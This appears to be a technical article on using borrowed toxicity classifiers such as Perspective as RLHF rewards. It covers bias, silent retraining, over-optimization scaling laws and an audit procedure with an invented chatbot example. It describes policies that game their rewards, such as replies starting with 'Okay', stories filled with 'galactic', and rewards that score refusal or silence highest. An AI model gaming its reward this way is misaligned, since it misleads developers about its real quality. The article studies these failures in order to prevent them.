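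Users who never ask for anything offensive may still have to rewrite their questions in another dialect to get a sensible answer. Some subjects may also become unavailable, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Attempts to debias the reward

One remedy is to correct the classifier before using it. Faal and colleagues trained theirs on six tasks at once. It predicted whether a comment was toxic, what kind of toxicity it contained, and whether it mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A separate output for "mentions Muslims" is meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse the mention with toxicity. F1 for detecting toxicity rose from 0.77 with one task to 0.89 with six.

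That gain doesn't show that the bias was gone, because F1 is calculated over all comments together and doesn't compare false alarms between groups. The training data also left out about 396,000 comments that some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. Bias is most likely to matter in these disputed cases. Extra tasks also can't correct the toxicity labels. If crowd workers marked a harmless comment in African American English as toxic, the classifier still learned that label.

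The researchers then used the classifier as the reward for reinforcement learning on a small version of GPT-2. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 20 fell from 44.7 to 1.8 per cent for prompts about African Americans, and from 37.4 to 1.8 per cent for prompts about European Americans. Perspective scored the continuations, and no humans rated them. The policy might have become fairer. But the reward classifier and Perspective had both learned from comments that Jigsaw labelled, so the policy might instead have learned to avoid whatever both rate as more toxic than it is.

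Perplexity gives a partial check. The policy's perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion. The researchers measured it on the policy's own continuations, so it indicates whether the writing was fluent, not whether the policy could still discuss each group. For example, the continuation of a prompt about "two Asian girls" was harmless and fairly fluent, but it immediately turned to a film studio and had nothing to do with the girls.

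Dialect bias has persisted beyond these early models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4 per cent lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often scored the White Mainstream English version higher.

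### One tool for labelling, training and grading

Biased rewards are easier to detect when evaluation uses a different measure, but Perspective was often used for both training and evaluation. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 were critiques, 83 compared Perspective with other detectors, 50 measured online discussions with it, 29 filtered training data with it, and 61 evaluated language models with it.

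Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, tested the resulting models on benchmarks that Perspective had also labelled, and then graded the models' outputs with Perspective. One of these benchmarks was RealToxicityPrompts, where Perspective's scores determined which prompts counted as toxic. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would do well at each stage because the standard contained the same errors.

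The review shows how common these uses were, but not how much the errors grew. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. Individual experiments provide more direct evidence.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective as both the reward and the main evaluation metric. The method repeatedly samples text from GPT-2, sorts it into five groups by reward, and trains the model to associate each group with a special token. At test time, the model receives the token for the highest-reward group. The table compares Quark with three alternatives on the same non-toxic prompts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, trained here on the same reward. The Perspective column gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, which was 3.5% for Quark. The last two columns give the percentage of paired continuations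 in which human raters rated one less toxic than the other.

| Compared with | Perspective, other system | Raters chose Quark | Raters chose the other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 52.0 | 21 | 7 |
| DAPT | 36.0 | 12 | 12 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 12 | 12 |

Perspective's toxicity figure for DAPT was ten times its figure for Quark, but the raters had no preference between them. They preferred Quark to untrained GPT-2, so their test could detect at least some differences. The raters' test was less sensitive to rare failures, because they compared single continuations, while Perspective's figure depended on the worst of 25. On a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing, the raters preferred Quark to DAPT by 16 to 10 per cent. Training on Perspective probably reduced toxicity, but by much less than Perspective's own scores suggest.

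Another reason to distrust that tenfold gap is that Perspective may have changed between the two measurements. Lu and colleagues scored Quark's text between January and May 2022 but copied DAPT's result from a paper published in 2021.

Other classifiers can also end up in both roles. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* used one hate-speech classifier both to find the most toxic of four small models and to provide the reward for training. It measured the outcome with a library's "toxicity metric" without naming the classifier behind it, so readers can't tell whether the evaluation was independent of the reward. For the largest model, with six billion parameters, average toxicity fell from 0.170 to 0.151 on 400 examples, which is within the noise given standard deviations near 0.3.

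Using a second classifier helps less if both learned from the same labels. Welbl and colleagues avoided Perspective for their output filter because they needed it for evaluation, but they trained the replacement on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* found the same relative results with an openly available classifier as with Perspective. This makes it less likely that the paper's comparison depended on one version of Perspective, but it doesn't rule out errors that the two classifiers share.

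### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective to correct weaknesses and keep up with changes in language. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much this changed its scores. In February 2023, they rescored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose existing scores dated from 2020 or earlier.

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction. The researchers report a net fall of 49 per cent in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46 per cent. Of about 25,000 full sentences originally in the highest quarter of the scale, only around 5,000 would have stayed there.

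Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence stating that Semen Padang is an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with compound swear words rose sharply.

Correcting a classifier used as a reward signal, however, doesn't correct the models already trained on it. A policy trained in 2020 would have lost reward for writing about that football club, and would still show the effect after Perspective's score had changed. If the service changes during a long training run, identical text also gets different rewards at the beginning and the end. Without version numbers, the developer might mistake the change in rewards for progress.

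HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had scored 37 models with Perspective and kept the old scores as it added new models. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues ran all the saved outputs through Perspective again. The share of outputs classified as toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Most of the other shifts were small, and the least toxic models hardly moved.

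Retraining also didn't affect all detoxification methods equally. The average worst-case toxicity score of UDDIA, a steering method published a few months earlier, fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had at release, and DAPT looked less toxic. So the copied DAPT score in the Quark comparison probably exaggerated Quark's advantage.

Mixing versions can cause subtler errors. Researchers commonly score new continuations with the current version but group the results by the old prompt labels. Thousands of harmless prompts then remain in the "toxic" group and tend to produce harmless continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations, the models looked more toxic, especially in response to toxic prompts.

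They recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model. The same check would work during training and take very little effort.

### Perspective's closure

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering new access requests in February 2026. It says one reason for the closure is lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI systems can do more.

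Models trained on Perspective will keep working, with whatever biases they learned. But developers who want to continue training them will need a different reward, which can change what the policy learns even if both rewards are called "toxicity". They also won't be able to compare a new model directly with old published scores, and a leaderboard based on Perspective can rank only outputs Perspective has already scored.

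Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of this record. The archive includes record identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on fixed examples, but not to score a policy's future outputs. Someone could train a classifier to imitate the archived scores, but a good imitation would reproduce Perspective's bias against dialects and identity terms, and it might score unfamiliar text differently from Perspective.

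The closure also makes the causes of that bias harder to trace, so Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

### The available successors

There is no direct replacement. The table compares the main options, drawing mostly on the assessment by Hartmann and colleagues.

| Option | Who defines the harm | Can someone repeat a score later? | Main weakness |
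|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its competition data | Yes, with saved weights | Treats profanity as toxic whatever the intent; covers seven languages, against Perspective's eighteen |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, in thirteen fixed categories | Not reliably, because the model behind the name can change | Depends on one company, as Perspective did |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | The user, in a written policy | Yes, with saved weights and the exact policy | Learned tendencies may override the policy |
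| General language model | The user, in a prompt | Only with a fixed model and prompt | May flag harmless features, such as the word "you" in online comments |

Detoxify is the easiest substitute for Perspective, but its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. It was also trained on data from Jigsaw, which built Perspective, so a good Detoxify score is weak evidence that a policy trained on Perspective avoided Perspective's errors.

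Forum operators are already turning to general language models. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, someone asked about the closure, and a reply recommended combining AI with Discourse's automation feature. This may suit moderation, where people can review disputed decisions, but rewards get no such review, and a training run may compute millions of them.

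Commercial services have problems beyond their changing versions. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Clarifai, along with Perspective. It found fairness problems and significant weaknesses in handling reworded inputs. A policy could exploit those weaknesses. The OpenAI model it tested, text-moderation-007, is older, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's current service.

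Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both results tied to a fixed version and clear documentation of what it can validly measure. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores. They also want any successor to be independent of the systems it evaluates.

They also require a successor to consider who is speaking, who is being addressed and what came before. On a forum, this could distinguish a slur used as an attack from the same word used affectionately within the group it once insulted. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model's output. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use reclaimed slurs as a member of the group might. A classifier that correctly permits a word in a person's comment may therefore give the wrong reward when a chatbot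 uses it.

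## The same failures in reward models trained for the task

A developer who finds no suitable classifier can train a reward model for the task instead. In the usual recipe, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model r then learns to predict these choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

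Training adjusts the reward model r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model's advantages over a borrowed classifier are that its labels follow the developer's instructions and the labelled text comes from the model the developer is about to optimize. These advantages would prevent over-optimization if borrowing were its only cause.

### A reward model in place of human judges

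*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the foundational measurement of these failures. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgments, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90 per cent of these comparisons. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, the standard for a good answer was the same in both, and any decline in the gold score had to come from errors in learning.

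They measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.4 for n = 16, 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. If the starting policy's gold score is zero, the gold score R follows

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Here a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best n is about 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting quality at 2.7 times that distance. This second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Meanwhile, the smaller model's score keeps rising. The researchers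 chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random errors alone would not make true quality peak and then decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then adds half a point of quality on average, however strong the selection. Quality declines only if the errors get worse on the outputs that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to policy drift.

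Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

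### More labels and newer models

Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more labels help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its comparisons had 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality is

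σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

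The product pM is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. The theory doesn't cover toxicity labels, but it suggests why an off-the-shelf classifier may support little optimization despite its huge training set. Perspective was trained on millions of online comments, but few of them may resemble what a chatbot would write.

The same decline occurred with a much larger policy. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies as a clinical counsellor. They used a reward model trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the final step. The share of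 replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a second experiment, with an open reward model for short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Tests with deliberately flawed answers

Benchmarks for reward models measure such errors without training a policy. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini inserted one flaw into a lawyer-approved answer while keeping its length and structure. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the held-out test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

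Some failures were much larger than the averages suggest. When the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats, one three-billion-parameter model scored the sound answer higher in only 21 per cent of pairs, while the best of the eight reached 77 per cent. Larger models were not always better, since a 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than one with three billion. These were general-purpose reward models, so some of their errors on legal questions may come from domain shift.

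*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four. The highest overall score was 84.1, but the same model scored only 66.3 per cent on instructions with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose in best-of-16 sampling.

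The scores predicted much less about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models that shared the policy's starting model and training prompts, those with middling scores worked about as well as those with high scores. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different fine-tuned model, even one built on the same Llama base model, or was trained on different prompts. Some of the top scorers on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. The researchers therefore advise copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

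The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that new teams often turn to off-the-shelf reward models or AI feedback because open human preference data is scarce. A downloaded reward model may measure roughly the right thing, but its new user faces much the same domain shift as someone who uses an off-the-shelf classifier.

### Labelling new outputs and retraining

Developers who train their own reward model can have people label the policy's latest outputs, then retrain the reward model on those labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed doing this in rounds, with a new reward model and policy each time. Later rounds supplied many more high-quality answers, from which the reward model could learn finer distinctions. In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues needed labels on the policy's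 latest outputs for summarization but not for simple changes of style.

Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels on the starting model's text may not lead to the best policy. A reward model that can't reproduce human judgment exactly will be most accurate on the text that is common in its training data, but the policy starts producing other text as it trains.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of retraining. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same, retraining adds b·d·log k to the gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two.

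Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a seven-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimization decreased over the rounds but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together worked best. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

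Baldo and colleagues also retrained their counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted high-scoring answers with answers showing the policy's recurring faults. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the new policy over-optimized again, mostly with different faults. This is weaker evidence against relabelling than it seems, because psychologists never labelled the new outputs. The researchers built the pairs from automatic judgments and the old reward model's scores.

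A developer who uses an off-the-shelf classifier unchanged can also collect new labels, but only to find the classifier's errors and help decide when to stop optimizing against it. Wolf and colleagues recommend combining new labels with the old ones, but this requires the original training data and the classifier's weights, neither of which Perspective's users had.

Another repair penalizes bad habits without changing the scorer. Every five training steps, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 recent outputs and describe any bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. A second model checked every new output for these habits, and each one it found lowered the output's score by 0.5 points. The final MindEval score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also judged this test, but another judge found a similar advantage. The method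 needs only outputs and scores, so it should work with an off-the-shelf classifier, though it can't detect a habit until the policy has acquired it.

### A classifier built from the model's own outputs

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should build the classifier from the target model's outputs. They red-teamed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 using a reward that was high when a classifier labelled the model's output false. People labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers added the third label after seeing that many outputs were opinions or too vague to judge. For comparison, they trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false.

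The custom classifiers made a better reward than the CREAK classifiers, although they were less accurate on false statements. The CREAK classifiers had 78 per cent accuracy on true claims and 75 per cent on false ones in their own validation data. The custom classifiers, which had three labels, got 90 per cent of true statements right but only 44 per cent of false ones and 19 per cent of the rest. Optimization against the custom classifiers raised the share of outputs they labelled false from 30 to 74 per cent, and many of these outputs resembled political misinformation. The CREAK classifiers labelled 95 per cent of the outputs optimized against them false, but those outputs had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many made no factual claim, and CREAK had no label for such text.

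Even before optimization began, the CREAK classifiers labelled 61 per cent of the original 20,000 statements false, while people labelled only 22 per cent false.

The third label can't fully explain why Casper and colleagues' classifier was harder to exploit, although they credit it with the improvement. When ChatGPT labelled the same statements with the same three options, the resulting classifiers were again easy to exploit, so the human labels seem to have mattered as well. The CREAK data used for comparison also differed in the source of its text, its definition of falsehood and its size. The researchers reported no human error rate for the optimized outputs.

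### Shared, aggravated and specific failures

The table sorts the failures by how much they depend on borrowing.

| Failure | Reward model trained for the task | Borrowed classifier | Role of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare overrated outputs become common | Yes, as with "Okay" and "galactic" | Yes | None; shared |
| Outputs lose variety | Yes, even with a perfect reward | Yes | None; shared |
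| Errors grow as the policy drifts | Yes, but new labels can reduce them | Yes, and the classifier stays fixed | Makes it worse |
| Text is unfamiliar before training starts | Little, if people labelled the starting model's outputs | Often a great deal | Makes it worse |
| The policy gains by saying less | Less likely, because people compare whole answers | Likely if the classifier checks for a single fault | Makes it worse |
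| Confidence passes for degree | Less, because people also compare two good answers | Yes, if the labels had only two categories | Makes it worse |
| Scores are biased against a dialect | Yes | Yes, and the user can't correct the labels | Makes it worse |
| The definition served another purpose | No | Yes | Sole cause |
| An outside owner changes or withdraws the scorer | No | Yes, with a hosted service | Sole cause |

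A developer's own labels, like those used to train an off-the-shelf classifier, can miss the intended meaning, because people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Preference models can also reward saying too much, whereas some classifiers reward saying less. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

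### The case for a general classifier

An off-the-shelf classifier could still be the better reward. A preference model may be trained on only a few thousand comparisons of one model's answers and learn to reward an incidental feature, such as length, instead of quality. An entailment or similarity model learns a narrower task, often from far more varied text. For example, a model trained with Roit and colleagues' entailment reward beat one trained on human feedback in automatic tests of consistency.

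Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, provide related evidence. They built a reward without training any reward model. For open-ended questions, it was

(words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are distinct) × (similarity of question and answer)

Contriever, an off-the-shelf model for finding relevant documents, computed the similarity. For questions with a definite answer, the reward dropped the length term and used similarity to a reference answer. Training on the full reward steadily raised the score assigned by a 34-billion-parameter gold model, and the resulting policies were competitive with those trained on strong open reward models. Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, but the score then fell.

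This supports using off-the-shelf parts more than using an off-the-shelf classifier alone. Kim and Seo chose the features by checking which combination kept the gold score rising, and the reward models they compared that combination with were also off the shelf.

Few experiments compare borrowed and purpose-built rewards under equal conditions. This would require training the same policy on each reward, with similar labelling budgets, and having independent people judge the outputs at several levels of optimization pressure. The sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues came close, but its judges were not independent. Lee and colleagues compared two borrowed toxicity classifiers with each other. Malik and colleagues kept the policy and training prompts fixed across 17 scorers, but all were preference models.

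## Auditing a borrowed classifier before optimizing against it

Developers can't tell from published experiments whether a particular classifier will make a good reward for a particular policy, so they have to test the combination themselves. They can detect many failures before a full training run. The table lists the audit steps, roughly from least to most effort, and the first ones need no training. If a step gives the result in the last column, the developers should change the reward and start again, or give up the plan.

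| Step | Cost | Failure it can detect | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the labelling instructions with the goal | A few hours | A definition written for another purpose | Even a perfect classifier would miss most of the faults that matter |
| Fix the version and find the input limit | A few hours | Scores that change; text that never affects the reward | The owner can change the model during training, or many outputs exceed the limit |
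| Score worthless outputs | Minutes | Rewards for silence, refusal or padding | A worthless output outscores a typical good one |
| Run functional tests and compare groups | A few days | Reliance on keywords; bias against a group or dialect | The classifier fails on text the policy needs to write |
| Have people label a sample of outputs | Several hundred labels | Domain shift; misleading scores | The highest-scoring outputs are worse than average |
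| Raise n in best-of-n | A thousand labels or more | Overrated outputs | Quality falls as n rises |
| Search for failures | Training an extra model | Exploits nobody suspected | The search finds bad, high-scoring outputs that the policy could easily learn |
| Run a short pilot | A small training run | Habits that develop during training | Quality falls, or an odd habit spreads, while the reward rises |

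This example and its figures are invented. An internet provider has a support chatbot that sometimes insults customers. Its developers want to train the chatbot using a downloaded classifier that scores news-site comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. The reward would be 1 minus the score.

### Instructions, versions and input limits

To compare the classifier's definition with the project's goal, one person labels a few dozen outputs by following the classifier makers' instructions, and another judges the same outputs by the project's goal. Neither sees the classifier's scores. The first person's labels stand in for the output of a perfect classifier, so any disagreement comes from the definition or from the two people's judgment.

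The provider's developers check 50 chatbot replies that customers complained about. Nine are toxic under the comment-labelling instructions. Support staff find 40 unacceptable, mostly because the chatbot blamed the customer, invented a charge or ignored the question. Even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss at least 31 of those 40. The developers therefore narrow their goal to removing insults and accept that they will need another reward for usefulness.

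To fix the classifier's version, developers need to save its weights and the code that prepares text for it. With a hosted service, they can only save a control set of texts and rescore it throughout training to detect changes, because the owner may retrain the model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

The documentation may omit the classifier's input limit, but developers can easily find it by appending the same insult to harmless texts of increasing length and noting where it stops affecting the score. In the invented case, this happens at about 350 words, and 2 per cent of the chatbot's replies are longer. The developers split those replies into parts and use the worst part's score.

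### Worthless outputs

In the next check, which takes minutes, developers write useless outputs and compare the classifier's rewards for them with its reward for a good answer. These are invented results for the provider, in a case where a customer's router has lost its connection.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct instructions | 0.972 |
| Nothing at all | 0.996 |
| An apology and a refusal to help | 0.994 |
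| Correct instructions, given five times | 0.970 |
| Correct instructions and 200 words of thanks | 0.983 |
| Correct instructions in Finnish, to a customer who wrote in English | 0.985 |
| Correct instructions for a different problem | 0.972 |
| Correct instructions that include "kill the process" | 0.714 |

These results make the classifier unsuitable as the only reward, because saying nothing receives the highest score. The differences among the top scores are small, but a training method that divides rewards by their group's standard deviation would magnify them. The one large difference comes from a mistake about a technical term.

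Small changes to good and bad answers can reveal further problems. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which of two answers is better. In the original mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, apparently because the model had learned to prefer the box.

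The researchers also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat, the edits then lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3, though its accuracy on unedited answers fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. Someone who can't retrain the classifier can still use the edits as tests.

### Functional tests for hate speech

A functional test checks one ability at a time with short cases whose right answer is clear. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 such tests for hate speech detectors, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the final set has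 3,728 cases.

The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020, counting anything above 0.5 as hateful. It was right in 76.6 per cent of all cases, but its accuracy varied greatly between the separate tests.

| Content of the test | Right answer | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100.0% |
| Swearing that attacks no group | Not hateful | 98.0% |
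| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then, so these figures are out of date, but the pattern matters for any reward. A policy trained on this score would lose reward for condemning hate speech in nearly the same way as for writing it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages, 27 for most of them.

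Few projects will find a ready-made test suite for their kind of text, but writing one is not difficult. The provider's developers write 30 cases for each of ten situations that support staff encounter. In one situation, a customer reports abuse from a technician and the chatbot acknowledges it with a reply such as "I'm sorry he called you an idiot." The classifier flags 22 of these 30 harmless replies. A chatbot trained on it would learn to change the subject when customers report abuse.

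Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that one particular weakness is absent.

### Groups and dialects

Templates also make it easy to compare groups, because developers can change only the group's name. One detector that Röttger and colleagues trained on tweets was right in 34.9 per cent of cases about women and in 69 to 74 per cent of cases about each of six other groups. Perspective was right in close to 80 per cent of cases for all seven. Comparing dialects requires pairs of real texts with the same meaning, since a template written in one dialect can't represent another.

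The size of gap that developers can tolerate depends on the KL penalty. If one kind of text earns g less reward than an equally good alternative, the optimal policy makes it less common relative to that alternative by a factor of exp(g/β). To keep this factor below F, the gap has to satisfy

g < β × log F

With β at 0.05 and a tolerance of 10 per cent (F = 1.1), the largest acceptable gap is about 0.005. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05, estimating their average to within 0.005 takes about 400 pairs.

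In the invented case, replies that explain settings for blind customers receive 0.04 less reward than comparable replies. The optimal policy would make them exp(0.04/0.05), or about 2.2, times rarer relative to those replies. Neither kind of reply is toxic, so the developers decide to give the same reward to every reply with a toxicity score below 0.05, which removes the gap for most of the replies about settings for blind customers.

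### How many outputs to label

People now have to read what the starting model writes. Suppose a fraction p of its outputs contain some error. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is

(1 − p)^n

If the true error rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 clean outputs in a row would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Statisticians would then say that the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, when n outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/n, so 3,000 clean outputs would put the rate below one in 1,000. Three errors in 300 would raise the limit to about 2.6 per cent.

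The limit applies only to the kind of output that people sampled, and only if they would have noticed an error. Even where it applies, selection can make rare errors more common. If the errors always scored highest, best-of-16 would turn a 1 per cent error rate into nearly 15 per cent. To be confident that the rate stays below 1 per cent after best-of-16, developers would need to label 4,800 outputs from the starting model and find no errors. Labelling 300 best-of-16 winners and finding no errors gives the same assurance with a sixteenth of the labels.

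The audit sample should favour high-scoring outputs because optimization selects them. If there are no ties, half of all best-of-16 winners come from the top 4.2 per cent of outputs for their prompt, and half of all best-of-256 winners come from the top 0.27 per cent. A uniform random sample of 300 outputs would contain about one from that top 0.27 per cent.

The provider's developers sort replies into four bands by toxicity score and have support staff label a random sample from each. The labellers see the customer's question but not the score. The results below are invented.

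| Toxicity score | Share of all replies | Replies labelled | Abusive | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 15% | 300 | 0 | 41% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 80% | 200 | 0 | 78% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.9% | 100 | 3 | 74% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.1% | 50 | 11 | 70% |

Weighting each band by its share of all replies gives an estimated abuse rate of 0.17 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain. None of the 200 replies sampled from the second band was abusive, yet the true rate there could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, and the band contains four-fifths of all replies. Abusive replies that the classifier scores as nearly harmless could therefore make up as much as 1.2 per cent of all replies.

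The table also shows that the scores are poorly calibrated for these replies. If they were calibrated, more than half of the replies scoring above 0.5 would be abusive, but only 22 per cent are. Abuse is so rare here that most high scores are false alarms, as they were in the detoxified models' text.

The last column is the most worrying. Replies in the lowest band are the least useful, because many of them are short apologies. If 15 per cent of the replies to each prompt fall in that band, they will make up 93 per cent of best-of-16 winners. Before running any selection, the developers can predict that usefulness will fall from 72 to about 44 per cent.

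They revise the reward by adding a score from a general preference model to their capped toxicity reward. Then they repeat the earlier checks.

### Raising n in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without training. Developers raise n in steps, for example from 4 to 16 to 64, and have a judge score the responses the classifier picks at each step. The judge must have played no part in the reward, which is why Qwen used two outside models to evaluate its guard-model experiment.

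The formula that Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives a scale for the pressure. To derive it, rank all possible outputs for a prompt by reward, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary sampling makes every position equally likely, while the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n for the winners,

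KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is about 1.8 at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256. The second test needs 16 times as much computing but adds only 2.7. Ties make the distance smaller because selection then has less effect.

The provider generates 256 replies to each of 300 new prompts. The invented results show the percentage of winners that support staff judged useful.

| n | KL divergence | Toxicity reward alone | Revised reward |
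|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60 | 77 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 44 | 82 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 38 | 84 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 33 | 80 |

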